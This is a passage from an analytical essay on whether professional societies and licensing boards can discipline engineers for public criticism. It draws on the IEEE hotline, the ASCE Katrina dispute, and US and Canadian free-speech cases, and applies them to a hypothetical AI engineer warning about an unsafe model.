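Salvador Castro, an engineer who had found a dangerous defect in breathing equipment for infants, used the hotline after his employer had fired him. Walter Elden, who helped to create the Member Conduct Committee, points out in ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* that Edgerton, Castro and the BART engineers had all lost their jobs before the IEEE supported them. The hotline at least let engineers seek advice while they were still employed.

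The hotline lasted a year. In August 1997 the Executive Committee ordered it to close immediately, on the recommendation of the IEEE's Insurance Committee, which thought the hotline too risky. According to Unger, the IEEE's lawyers feared that someone would sue over the advice. Unger, who chaired the Ethics Committee and answered many of the enquiries himself, says nobody asked his committee to put its case. He had contacted other organisations with similar services, including the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and told him that nobody had ever sued over one.

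In February 1998 a task force appointed by the Executive Committee recommended reopening the hotline. It had obtained insurance quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover. The IEEE's treasurer said the Insurance Committee found the policies unsatisfactory, but did not explain why. Another officer suggested that the Ethics Committee's bylaw might not permit a hotline. The president then sent Unger out of the room while the Executive Committee heard from its lawyer, and the committee rejected the recommendation. Unger later asked for the task force's report and was told that, in effect, it did not exist.

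Unger's committee had also proposed a fund, paid for by voluntary contributions, for engineers in trouble with their employers. The IEEE's lawyer worried that payments from it could endanger the society's tax exemption, which forbids it to enrich insiders. He advised asking the tax authorities for a ruling first. When Unger's committee agreed, it heard a new objection that the request might prompt the authorities to look for violations elsewhere in the IEEE. The proposal went no further. Unger notes that the American Association of University Professors, which had the same tax status, had run a similar fund for over 40 years.

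Almost everything known about the IEEE's reasons comes from Unger, who had lost the argument. A contributor to IEEE Spectrum's *Nine ways to restore ethics advice and support to strengthen IEEE's tagline* writes that the IEEE never published its own explanation in its magazines. IEEE SSIT's tribute to Unger, *Remembering an Ethical Engineering Advocate*, confirms the closure and attributes it to a backlash from a board that found the reforms "too much, too soon".

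Unger makes a good case that the lawyers exaggerated the danger, but the danger was real. He notes that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had to pay $4.74 million in damages and costs over a dispute about an industry standard. He argues that the IEEE accepted larger risks in its own standards work. If he is right, the IEEE was willing to take legal risks for its technical work but not for members who faced retaliation. A professional body for AI engineers could make the same choice, so a promise of support in its code would be worth little without money and insurance to pay for it.

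### ASCE and the New Orleans levees

Whereas the BART engineers had asked societies for help against their employer, ASCE in New Orleans was working with the organisation that critics blamed, the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps set up a task force to study the levee failures, and the Corps' commander, Lieutenant General Carl Strock, asked ASCE to review the work, according to UT Austin's *New Orleans Levee Report Completed by Panel*. ASCE's panel also advised the task force during the study, in what the National Academies (2006) described as "oversight and ongoing dialogue", so it was reviewing work that it had helped to shape. The Corps gave ASCE a grant of $1.1 million for the study, according to Fox News' *Engineering society accused of covering up design flaws in investigations*.

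Raymond Seed, a civil engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, led a separate investigation funded by the National Science Foundation. His team and ASCE's field team cooperated at first. On 2 November 2005, Seed gave a Senate committee a preliminary report of the two teams' combined findings (Seed, 2005).

In October 2007 Seed sent ASCE's president a 42-page complaint. He alleged that ASCE had colluded with the Corps to undermine independent investigations, and that the Corps had played down its own mistakes in its inquiry, which led to further mistakes in rebuilding the levees. He said that at a meeting during his team's first week in Louisiana, Lawrence Roth, ASCE's deputy executive director, and Paul Mlakar, a senior scientist at the Corps, tried to stop the team from speaking at a news conference the next day. During the four-hour argument that followed, a member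 of his team passed round a note that read "Coverup!!", according to Sturgis (2007), in *NOLA levee investigator charges engineer group, Army Corps with unethical behavior*.

Seed had used the society's own complaints process. His letter became public because Rosenthal, founder of the campaign group Levees.org, posted it online. Major General Don Riley of the Corps denied that there had been a cover-up and pointed out that its own staff lived in New Orleans.

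ASCE's public record makes a complete cover-up hard to believe. In a March 2006 letter, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Want Levees in New Orleans to Be Checked*, ASCE urged the Corps to check the city's remaining levees. In April 2007 Roth himself told students he would call Katrina's destruction of the city the worst engineering catastrophe in American history, according to Auburn University's *Roth discusses engineering failures surrounding Hurricane Katrina in AU lecture*. Later that year, ASCE's panel reported that poor design and the Corps' use of incorrect data had caused the levees to fail. But Seed's complaint about the news conference concerned the first weeks after the flood. ASCE could have tried to delay criticism in 2005 and still published its own in 2007.

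The press release for the panel's report caused a separate quarrel with its call to move beyond "sound-bites and armchair theories". Critics thought the release implied that the storm was more to blame than the engineering. The *Letter to David G. Mongan*, an open letter to the society's next president, accepted that the report was fair but asked him to retract the release.

ASCE responded to the complaints with two reviews. For one, it asked Sherwood Boehlert, a retired congressman, to examine how the society conducted and funded its investigations. His panel recommended that a federal standards agency handle the money for the more expensive investigations. Construction Equipment Guide called this a vindication for the engineers who had spoken out.

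ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct examined the specific allegations. After 13 months of interviews and reading thousands of emails, it announced in April 2009 that it would bring no misconduct charges. But it found two errors in the press release, according to ENR's *ASCE ethics committee clears staff and members*. The release wrongly described the storm surge in Mississippi as higher than the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. It also misused a scenario from the Corps' inquiry to estimate the deaths and damage New Orleans would have suffered if its floodwalls had held, and a later correction did not fix this error. D. Wayne Klotz, ASCE's president by then, said the result should reaffirm confidence in the society's findings.

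All the committee's members had to be past directors of ASCE, so former leaders of the society were judging its staff and members, though their decision may still have been right. ENR's *Internal Review Clears Society of Ethics Violations* quotes the committee's chair as saying it had filed no charges against "any of the individuals named". That could mean that Roth never tried to stop the news conference, or that he did and the committee thought this didn't breach the code. Seed's allegation is detailed, but neither review is known to have confirmed it.

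ASCE did change its procedures. The *ASCE Post-Disaster Assessment Manual* (Schwartz, Corley and colleagues, 2009) bars anyone acting for a funder from choosing or joining an assessment team or contributing to its work. A computing society that accepted money from an AI company to review its safety tests would need a similar rule. The rule protects the review from the funder's influence, but not a member who publicly disagrees with the review. The manual even requires outside organisations to sign confidentiality agreements before they join the team's advisory discussions.

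### The rule on other engineers' reputations

ASCE's code at the time of the Katrina dispute forbade members to injure another engineer's reputation "maliciously or falsely", or to "indiscriminately criticize another's work". Anyone who blamed the flooding of New Orleans on bad design was criticising the engineers who designed the levees. An honest and accurate critic could answer a charge of malice or falsehood, but would have found it harder to predict what a committee might call indiscriminate.

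ASCE is not known to have used the rule against Seed or any other Katrina critic. ASCE (2006), published a few months after the flood, describes a case in which its conduct committee cleared the people who wrote a report analysing another firm's work. But the committee was willing to investigate members for public criticism. ASCE (2010) describes a member who questioned a bridge's design without reviewing the designer's calculations or drawings. Another member sent the committee press coverage of a legislative hearing on the bridge, and that was enough for it to open a case.

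The rule could also protect critics. *Exercise judgment in disagreements with other engineers* (Hoke, 2025) recounts an older dispute about a delayed highway project. Two consulting engineers wrote a report suggesting that part of the road could open early. The state's chief highway engineer told a reporter that they "clearly didn't know what they were talking about". A senior colleague at their firm filed an ethics complaint against him, and he then filed one against them. ASCE's committee cleared the two consultants and found that the chief engineer had broken the rule, partly because he could not point to anything in the report that supported his attack. ASCE sent him a letter of censure.

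The consultants had stated their assumptions, said where their data were preliminary and invited other experts to comment. An AI engineer could do the same with her test results. But the committee also noted that the consultants had not suggested any fault in the existing work, and an engineer who gives a safety warning usually has to suggest one.

By 2015 the society judged the levees as harshly as many of its critics did. ASCE (2015) compared the levee failure to the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse and blamed it on design flaws and on faulty decisions by the people who designed and managed the system. A member who had said so in the first weeks after the flood would have had less evidence and could have faced a complaint from the engineers she blamed.

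## American licensing boards and compulsory bars

A state licensing board, unlike ASCE, could have stopped a critic of the New Orleans levees from working. But a state board is part of the government, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from restricting freedom of speech. American courts have relied on the amendment to stop engineering boards from punishing technical criticism. The two engineers in the leading cases had no licence, so the courts did not have to decide what a board may do to a licensed engineer.

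Much of the argument in these cases concerns how closely a court should examine a restriction. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the restriction. Under rational basis review, it only has to show that the restriction is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins.

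### Traffic lights in Oregon

Mats Järlström, who had studied electronics in Sweden, began to analyse traffic lights after a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught his wife in 2013. He concluded that the yellow light was too short for turning drivers.

Traffic engineers commonly set the yellow light at *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds, where *t* is the driver's reaction time, *v* the speed of approach and *a* the rate of braking. This gives a driver who is too close to stop just enough time to reach the junction without slowing down. But a driver who is turning has to slow down, and if she brakes to a speed *u*, she needs *t* + (*v* − *u*/2)/*a* seconds to cover the same distance. At 30 miles an hour, with one second to react and braking of 10 feet per second squared, the usual formula gives 3.2 seconds. A driver who slows to 15 miles an hour needs 4.3 seconds, so the light could turn red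 before she reaches the junction, and she could get a ticket even though she drove safely.

Järlström sent his calculations to Oregon's engineering board and talked to the media about them. The board investigated him for two years and fined him $500. Accounts differ on why. His lawyers, in the Institute for Justice's *Oregon Engineer Scores Win in Court* (2017), said it was for talking publicly about the mathematics of traffic lights. The NSPE, whose members are licensed engineers, said it was for calling himself an "engineer" in documents and interviews. The Register (2019) gave both reasons. The difference matters because a rule about titles, unlike one about the mathematics, would have let him publish the same equations under another description.

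Magistrate Judge Stacie Beckerman records in *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018) that Järlström sued the board's members in April 2017, seeking a declaration and an injunction. The court granted a preliminary injunction in May. The board then admitted that it had violated his First Amendment rights and tried to have the case closed. Järlström objected that the admission would not fully protect his rights or those of other Oregonians, and in December 2017 Beckerman let the case continue.

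A year later, on 28 December 2018, Beckerman largely ruled for Järlström and made the injunction permanent, according to Wilson's *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit* (2019). The ruling allowed him to discuss his theories and call himself an engineer. She found that the board had a "history of overzealous enforcement actions" and that its restrictions on the word "engineer" were substantially overbroad. The board's account, OSBEELS's *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (2019), describes the suit as a challenge to the state's laws on both the title and the practice of engineering. The practice law remained in force, and the NSPE stressed that only licensed engineers may practise professionally in Oregon or call themselves professional engineers.

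The injunction also has an exception that matters for employees. IEEE Spectrum reports that it covers what Järlström says outside any job or contract with a body that sets or approves traffic-light timing. Within such a job or contract, it covers him only if a licensed engineer reviews the work and accepts responsibility for it. Järlström criticised the lights as an outsider. If a state required a licence to test AI models before release, an unlicensed tester employed by the developer would seem closer to the exception than he was. The court did not decide whether the board could punish an employee who falls within the exception for giving an interview about her work.

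### A drainage pipe in North Carolina

Wayne Nutt, a retired chemical engineer, got into trouble over a drainage pipe. He had practised without a licence from 1967 to 2013 under an exemption for engineers in industry, according to *Nutt v. Ritter* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2023). (A similar exemption in an AI licensing law could put most staff at AI companies beyond a board's reach.) In retirement he told officials in Wilmington about errors in local development plans, and some developers changed their designs as a result.

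In 2020 Nutt agreed to testify for homeowners who blamed flooding during Hurricane Florence on a negligently designed stormwater system. He calculated how much water one pipe could carry under different conditions and concluded that obstructions would make the system overflow. At his deposition in March 2021, an opposing lawyer suggested that he was practising engineering without a licence. The board agreed, writing that expert testimony on engineering required a licence and that it had taken action against unlicensed people before.

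Nutt testified anyway in April. An expert witness for the other side then complained to the board, which charged him in May. In July the board told him that it had enough evidence to support the charge, that the offence was a misdemeanour, and that he must stop giving engineering opinions, "including in testimony". It also named him in its newsletter. The witness had a professional interest in discrediting Nutt, and an AI engineer's manager might report her to a licensing board for a similar reason.

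Nutt had already sued in June. During the case, the board narrowed its position, saying that it would act only against the report behind his testimony and not against the testimony itself. It argued that investigating a pipe and writing up the results was engineering conduct, which a state can reserve for licence holders.

Chief Judge Richard Myers rejected this argument in December 2023. He reasoned that courts do not separate the act of creating speech, such as the calculations behind a report, from the finished product. The board had acted because the report contained engineering opinions, so its ban depended on content and strict scrutiny should apply. He did not need to apply it, because the ban failed even intermediate scrutiny. The board had no evidence that it had seriously considered a milder rule, or that requiring witnesses to disclose that they were unlicensed would work less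 well. North Carolina already forbids unlicensed people to use the official stamp that certifies an engineer's work, and the board's own expert said that the public would probably rely on that certification.

Myers therefore held the licensing law unconstitutional as applied to unlicensed expert testimony and reports. His point about preparation is the most useful for AI engineers, because a board that could not punish a safety warning might try to punish the testing behind it. Under Myers's reasoning, the First Amendment would protect an outsider who tested a model to publish the results. It would less clearly protect the engineer in the example, who tested the model to help her employer decide whether to release it.

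### When a licensing rule regulates conduct

Five months after Nutt's victory, the same North Carolina board won a case against Michael Jones, who ran a drone photography business. Jones wanted to sell aerial maps and three-dimensional models from which customers could take measurements, but he had no surveyor's licence. In 2018 the board told him it was investigating whether he was surveying illegally, and he eventually stopped developing the mapping business. He sued, arguing that a map is speech.

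His appeal depended on *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about notices that California required pregnancy clinics to display. Several lower courts had treated "professional speech", meaning what licensed professionals say in their work, as a separate category with less protection. The Supreme Court refused to recognise that category. It accepted, however, that states could require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech, and could regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affected speech. The Court's example of the second was a law requiring doctors to give patients information before an abortion, which regulated speech only as part of a medical procedure. California's notices applied to everyone who visited a clinic, whether or not they had a procedure there.

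In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, Judge Wynn (2024) set out how the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit would distinguish licensing rules that regulate conduct from those that regulate speech. A court is more likely to find that a rule regulates conduct if the work has legal, economic, health or safety consequences, and he listed engineering among such fields. It is more likely to find that a rule regulates speech if the speech takes place in a traditionally public setting, or if the rule appears to target unpopular or dissenting views. Whether someone used words does not settle the question, since a doctor who writes a prescription is practising medicine and a silent protest is speech.

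The court treated Jones's maps as conduct. Customers would rely on his measurements to buy fencing or settle boundaries, and Wynn cited a Massachusetts case in which owners had to remove part of a building that crossed a boundary by 13.2 inches. Jones would deliver the maps privately, and nobody suggested that they expressed a dissenting view. The court therefore applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny, which let the state rely on common sense. Myers had demanded evidence that the board had tried milder measures. Wynn said a disclaimer might have been enough to protect Jones's customers, but the board did not have to prove otherwise.

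Wynn quoted Myers's test with approval, so he did not reject the ruling in Nutt's case. The two decisions are consistent if what matters is what each man was using his expertise for. Jones wanted to sell measurements to people who would act on them, while Nutt was using calculations to argue in a public court that officials and builders had made a mistake. An AI engineer who certified a model for a customer would be in Jones's position. If she told the public that her company's tests were inadequate, she would be closer to Nutt's.

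### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The U.S. Supreme Court gave licensed professionals more protection in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She used only conversation, not drugs or physical methods. Anyone in Colorado could complain about a counsellor to a state board, which could fine the counsellor, put them on probation or revoke their licence.

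The lower courts had held that Colorado was regulating a treatment and restricting speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that talking to clients was all Chiles did, and that the state could not turn her words into conduct by calling them a treatment. He also wrote that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her help a client accept his sexual orientation but not try to help him change it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply more rigorous scrutiny, rather than striking down the law itself.

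The decision narrowed the exception for conduct. A law does not qualify just because it mostly regulates conduct and only sometimes affects speech. Gorsuch described two situations in which the exception applies. In the first, the speech is closely bound up with separate unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell contraband. In the second, the law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. A board would struggle to fit a newspaper interview about a failed safety test into either situation.

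Colorado had also argued that states could forbid substandard care even when the care consisted of words. Gorsuch answered that a profession's consensus changes. Medical experts once classified homosexuality as a disorder, and under Colorado's argument a state could then have punished counsellors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. He therefore rejected the standard of care as the limit on what a professional may say. This reasoning helps an AI engineer who notices a danger before most of her colleagues accept that it exists.

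The Court distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury. Gorsuch wrote that this burden leaves some room for speech, while Colorado could take a counsellor's licence just for expressing a view. Sharma's proposed tribunal would hear complaints without proof of a concrete injury, which after *Chiles* would make it harder to defend if it disciplined engineers for what they said.

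Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but left for a future case how courts should review a law that restricts speech on a subject without favouring either side. She thought such a law might not always need strict scrutiny when it applies in a doctor's or counsellor's office, where there may be little risk that the government is suppressing ideas.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states had long regulated medical care and that Chiles was providing care, not just talking. But she noted that the law left Chiles free to criticise the ban and to tell anyone that she thought the therapy worked. She argued for lighter scrutiny of speech that forms part of treatment. The justices therefore disagreed about what a professional may say to a client, which is a harder case for free speech than public criticism.

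Commentators disagreed about the consequences. The Bloomberg Government opinion column *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argued that the decision sharply reduced the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say to clients and the public. Another, *Doctors Can't Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door*, supported the decision but accepted that some professionals would probably be free to say foolish or dangerous things. Both expected boards to lose power over speech. The more cautious reading is that the Court ruled on one-sided restrictions and left room for neutral ones.

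*Chiles* also raises doubts about Wynn's test. The counselling was private and could affect a client's health, which would suggest conduct under Wynn's factors, yet the Court treated it as speech. Wynn had also cited an earlier ruling that upheld a similar ban on conversion therapy. But Gorsuch accepted that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications, and North Carolina had only required Jones to qualify before selling maps.

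The Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's case on 20 April 2026, along with a similar one from California, according to Suderman (2026), writing for the organisation that represented Jones. Declining to hear a case does not mean that the Court approves of the lower court's decision. In May, 360 Virtual Drone Services' *Petition for Rehearing* (2026) asked the Court to reconsider in light of *Chiles*. The request was still pending on 16 June, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

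### Engineers and lawyers who hold a licence

Järlström and Nutt could argue that they did not need a licence to say what they said. A licensed engineer can't use that argument, because the board has authority over her whether or not an interview counts as engineering. She also has to follow conduct rules that never applied to them. Under the model rules of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, to which the American state boards belong, licence holders may express professional opinions publicly only when they have adequate knowledge of the facts and have evaluated the subject competently. The rules also restrict the disclosure of a client's or employer's information.

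Under *Chiles*, someone who accepts a licence does not give up her right to speak. But a board has more grounds for acting against her than it had against Nutt. It could charge her with evaluating her test results incompetently, or with disclosing information she had a duty to protect, without mentioning that she had criticised anyone.

The best-known American example is the case of Charles Marohn, a Minnesota civil engineer who founded Strong Towns, a group that campaigns against conventional road design. He often accuses his profession of building dangerous streets. His licence expired in 2018, and he renewed it in 2020. After someone complained, the state board sought to discipline him for calling himself a professional engineer while it was lapsed. Marohn said the complaint was retaliation for his criticism, and in 2021 he sued in federal court.

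The board charged Marohn with using a protected title while his licence was out of date, a charge that did not depend on whether he was right about roads. A state has a strong reason to prevent false claims about who is licensed, so his case is weaker than that of Järlström, who only called himself an engineer. Marohn's case also shows how paperwork can leave a licensed critic vulnerable. Hostile colleagues may look for a breach unrelated to what the critic said, and the board may have good legal grounds to act on their complaint even if they made it out of spite.

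Lawyers provide clearer examples of discipline for public statements. Dominic Gentile, a defence lawyer in Nevada, held a press conference in 1988 at which he said that his client was innocent and that the police were more likely suspects. The state bar reprimanded him for breaking a rule on trial publicity. In *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), the Supreme Court overturned the reprimand because the rule was too vague for him to know what he could say. But the Court also held that a state may discipline lawyers for statements substantially likely to prejudice a trial, a lower standard than the Court applies to the press. It reasoned that lawyers in a case have special access to information and a duty to protect the fairness of the trial.

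A board for AI engineers could make a similar argument, since the engineers also have information that the public lacks. The comparison is weak, because the rule in Gentile's case protects a jury for a limited time, and the public doesn't need similar protection from information about a model. But the case shows that a court may give insiders less freedom to speak than outsiders. It also shows the value of a clear rule, since Gentile escaped punishment after trying to follow a vague one.

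Courts are less willing to protect knowingly false statements. A New York court suspended Rudy Giuliani's law licence in 2021 and disbarred him in 2024 over false claims about the 2020 election, including public claims he made while representing Donald Trump. In 2021 it rejected his free speech defence, holding that lawyers may not knowingly misrepresent facts when acting for a client. An AI engineer who invented test results would be open to the same kind of charge, but an engineer who reported real results and drew a disputed conclusion from them would not.

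### Compulsory dues and collective statements

A dissenter can also object to what a professional body says on her behalf. Many American states require lawyers to join a state bar. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), members complained that the bar was spending their dues on political causes they opposed. The Supreme Court held that a bar could use compulsory dues to regulate the profession or improve legal services, but not to promote political views unconnected with those purposes. It could pay for disciplining lawyers, for example, but not for a campaign on gun control or nuclear weapons.

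The Court based this rule on its treatment of trade unions, which could then charge public employees who refused to join a share of the cost of collective bargaining. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) the Court ended those charges, holding that they forced employees to subsidise speech they disagreed with. Lawyers in several states argued that compulsory bar dues should end too, but the Court has not overruled *Keller*, and lower courts have continued to follow it.

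Recent appeals have instead tested the limits of *Keller*. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against the Louisiana bar, whose social media posts had included advice on the health benefits of walnuts. The court held that even harmless advice was outside the bar's purpose if it was unconnected to legal practice. A member did not have to show that the bar was promoting a controversial cause.

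In 2018 the Oregon State Bar's magazine published a statement against white nationalism next to one from other lawyers' groups that criticised Donald Trump. Daniel Crowe, a member of the bar, objected to the use of his dues and to the appearance that he agreed. In *Crowe v. Oregon State Bar* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the bar had infringed his freedom of association. Readers could take the criticism of Trump as the collective view of lawyers who were required to join, and the criticism was not sufficiently related to the bar's work.

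These rulings would help an AI engineer less than they first appear to. Suppose a compulsory association of AI engineers announced that a model was safe to release, but one member believed the model had failed its tests. Model safety is closely related to the profession's work, so under *Keller* the association could probably spend her dues on the announcement. She would have a better case against its spending them on a campaign for tax relief for data centres. After *Crowe*, she could still object that the announcement made her appear to agree with it, though a statement that the association does not speak for every member might answer that objection.

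*Keller* and *Crowe* concern compelled support for someone else's message. If the association punished the engineer for publicly contradicting its announcement, she would rely on the more direct protection in *Chiles*.

### Antitrust law

The NSPE defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the ban violated the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for engineering, because Congress had already chosen competition in that Act. It also upheld an order that stopped the society from issuing official opinions that called competitive bidding unethical. A professional body for AI engineers therefore could not justify an agreement on prices by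 saying that the agreement would make models safer.

The 2015 ruling that Sharma cites on state boards is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent letters telling people without a dental licence to stop whitening teeth. The Court denied the board immunity because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. Nutt received similar letters but relied on the First Amendment.

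An employee who criticises her own company usually isn't competing with anyone, so neither case would help her much. An independent tester who sells safety evaluations might have a claim if a board run by engineers from large AI companies took away her licence after she published unfavourable results. She could argue that the companies had used the board to remove an unwelcome evaluator, but she would need evidence of harm to competition as well as to herself.

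A federal board might escape even that claim. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the US Postal Service was not subject to antitrust liability because it was part of the federal government. A federal AI board could make the same argument, whoever sat on it. Congress would have to write a limit on industry control into the law creating the board.

### A federal ban on "alarming" statements

Suppose Congress created the kind of board Sharma proposes, and the board adopted a conduct rule against "alarming" public statements about AI. An engineer then tells a newspaper that her company's model is unsafe, and the board starts proceedings to suspend her licence.

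She would probably win. The rule would punish her for an interview, which involves no client work and no unlawful act apart from the speech itself. The rule would let her manager tell the same newspaper that the model was safe, so the board would be discriminating by viewpoint. The board might argue that it was preventing panic, but a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why it could not publish a correction instead. The rule is also vague, because even an accurate account of a serious danger is alarming, and an engineer could not reliably tell how much danger she could mention.

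The board would have a better chance of defending a rule that members must not make public claims about a model's safety without adequate evidence. The rule would apply to reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, and so raise the question that Kagan left open. But she was discussing conversations in doctors' and counsellors' offices, and the government has a weaker case for controlling what professionals tell newspapers. A court would also look at how the board used the rule. If the board disciplined engineers who warned of dangers and ignored executives who made unsupported promises, those engineers could argue that it was punishing only one side.

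A confidentiality rule would be the board's strongest option. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the law on promises applied to everyone, not just the press. The board could similarly argue that its rule covered any member who revealed an employer's test results, good or bad. An engineer could still say she thought the model was dangerous, but without the results she would have difficulty persuading anyone, and a company could easily dismiss her warning as an opinion. The board might therefore be able to stop her from disclosing her most important evidence, unless a whistleblower law protected the disclosure.

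The board could also accuse her of running the tests badly. Licensing boards ordinarily check the quality of professional work, and the First Amendment does not excuse negligence. To defeat the charge, she would have to show either that her work was sound or that the board had brought the case because of the interview.

She might be able to sue before being punished. Chiles sued before Colorado disciplined her, and Nutt before his board reached its finding. In both cases the courts accepted that a credible threat of enforcement was enough for them to sue. Järlström got a preliminary injunction about a month after filing, but waited another 19 months for the final ruling. Nutt waited two and a half years for his. The engineer has three weeks before the release, so she would need a temporary order at once or would have to speak without knowing whether she would keep her licence.

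### Why private societies can punish speech

None of this would protect her from the ACM or the IEEE, because they are private organisations. The First Amendment restricts only Congress and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states. A voluntary society could adopt the rule against alarming statements and expel her for breaking it. For the same reason, the Constitution would not stop a private employer from dismissing her.

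The Constitution may even protect a computing society that expels a dissenter. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a private association could exclude a member whose presence would interfere with the message it wanted to express. If a court ordered the society to readmit the dissenter, the society could argue that the order violated its freedom of association.

The position would change if the government were behind the expulsion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. An official who threatened the ACM to get a critic expelled could break that rule. If a state required people working in AI to belong to a society, an expelled member could argue that the society was exercising the state's power and had to respect the First Amendment.

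Otherwise she would have to rely on the society's own rules and on state law. California's highest court held in 1974 that a society of orthodontists had to give an applicant a fair procedure before rejecting him, because membership affected his career. An AI engineer facing expulsion from an influential society might claim the same right in California. If her claim succeeded, she would be entitled to know the charge and answer it, but the society could still expel her if its rules clearly prohibited what she had said.

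## Health regulators that disciplined members for public criticism: Canada and Poland

Sharma models her disciplinary tribunal for AI engineers on medicine, where regulators have often dealt with members who criticise other people's care. In Canada, a nursing regulator fined a nurse over a Facebook post. In Poland, medical courts reprimanded doctors for criticising colleagues. Judges later ruled against the regulators in those cases. The regulator did win in the case of Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist, but he had insulted people on social media and was not warning anyone of a danger.

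These regulators got their power from statute, so their members could claim a right to free expression that members of the ACM or the IEEE do not have against their societies. In both countries, that right is weaker than the one American courts apply to licensing boards. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression but allows limits that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Poland, allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting health or someone's reputation.

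### The Canadian balancing test

Canadian courts review professional discipline using a test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Doré v. Barreau du Québec* (2012). The law firm Harper Grey recounts that the Quebec bar reprimanded Gilles Doré, a lawyer, for writing an inflammatory private letter to a judge who had criticised him in a ruling. The Canadian Judicial Council also criticised the judge for his behaviour, but the Supreme Court upheld Doré's reprimand because his letter was so abusive.

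Under the *Doré* test, a disciplinary panel first considers the purposes of the statute it enforces, such as protecting patients. It then asks how best to protect the member's freedom of expression while serving those purposes, and weighs how severely a penalty would interfere with that freedom. A court reviewing the decision asks whether it reflects "a proportionate balancing of the Charter protections at play", a phrase that Administrative Law Matters' *Lost in Translation* (2012) treats as the key passage for judicial review. Later rulings added that the panel must restrict freedom of expression as little as reasonably possible.

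The court lets a decision stand if it falls within a range of acceptable outcomes, even if the judges would have struck a different balance or chosen a milder penalty. If Canada licensed AI engineers, a panel made up largely of engineers would therefore be the first to judge how valuable a colleague's warning was.

The Supreme Court gave critics more protection in *Groia v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2018). During a trial, the defence lawyer Joseph Groia repeatedly accused prosecutors of misconduct, and his law society suspended him for a month. His accusations rested partly on a mistake about the law, but the Court overturned the finding against him because he had made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Groia was speaking in a courtroom, where lawyers have a duty to argue fearlessly, so the ruling doesn't automatically cover press interviews. But an AI engineer who misread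 a test after careful work would want a board to apply the same rule.

### A nurse's post about her grandfather

Carolyn Strom, a registered nurse in Saskatchewan, was on maternity leave in February 2015 when she wrote on Facebook about the care her late grandfather had received. According to Global News, she said some staff at his care home in Macklin were not up to speed on end-of-life care. She named no staff. York University's *Strom v SRNA* (2020), a commentary on the case, adds that she asked the staff to do better, encouraged other families to speak up and linked to a newspaper article on palliative care. She also shared the post on Twitter and tagged the provincial health minister and the leader of the opposition. She mentioned being a nurse only in her replies to comments.

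Nurses at the home reported her to the Saskatchewan Registered Nurses' Association, which regulated the profession. The association charged her with failing to use proper channels, damaging the reputation of the home and its staff, not getting all the facts first, and using her status as a nurse for personal purposes. Its discipline committee found her guilty of professional misconduct. She had to pay a $1,000 fine and $25,000 for the costs of the proceedings, according to paNOW, a local news site. A regulator could therefore impose a heavy financial burden even when it chose a small fine.

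After the verdict, the association said that it did not want to muzzle nurses on social media (Thomson, 2018, *Appeal Dismissed For Nurse Fined After Social Media Post*). Its committee accepted that it was restricting Strom's freedom of expression, but thought this was justified because she had harmed the reputation of the home's nurses and undermined public confidence in them. A lower court upheld the decision in 2018, reasoning that the law gave the committee a great deal of leeway.

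The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the committee's decision against Strom in October 2020. Justice Brian Barrington-Foote accepted that a regulator may set standards for what nurses say publicly about health care, and that encouraging them to use proper channels serves a legitimate purpose. But he found that the committee had ignored the context. It had treated the post as venting, without considering that Strom was a grieving granddaughter or that the linked article made her comments part of a wider argument about palliative care. It also had not worked out how readers would understand the post, so it could not know whether the post harmed the profession.

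Barrington-Foote also wrote that a balanced post by a nurse calling for better care would not usually justify a finding of misconduct. He noted that nobody had shown Strom's posts to be false or exaggerated. infonews.ca's *Appeal Court quashes fine against Saskatchewan nurse who made critical Facebook post* quotes him as writing, "Criticism of the health-care system is manifestly in the public interest." He added that criticism from people who work in the system can increase public confidence in it.

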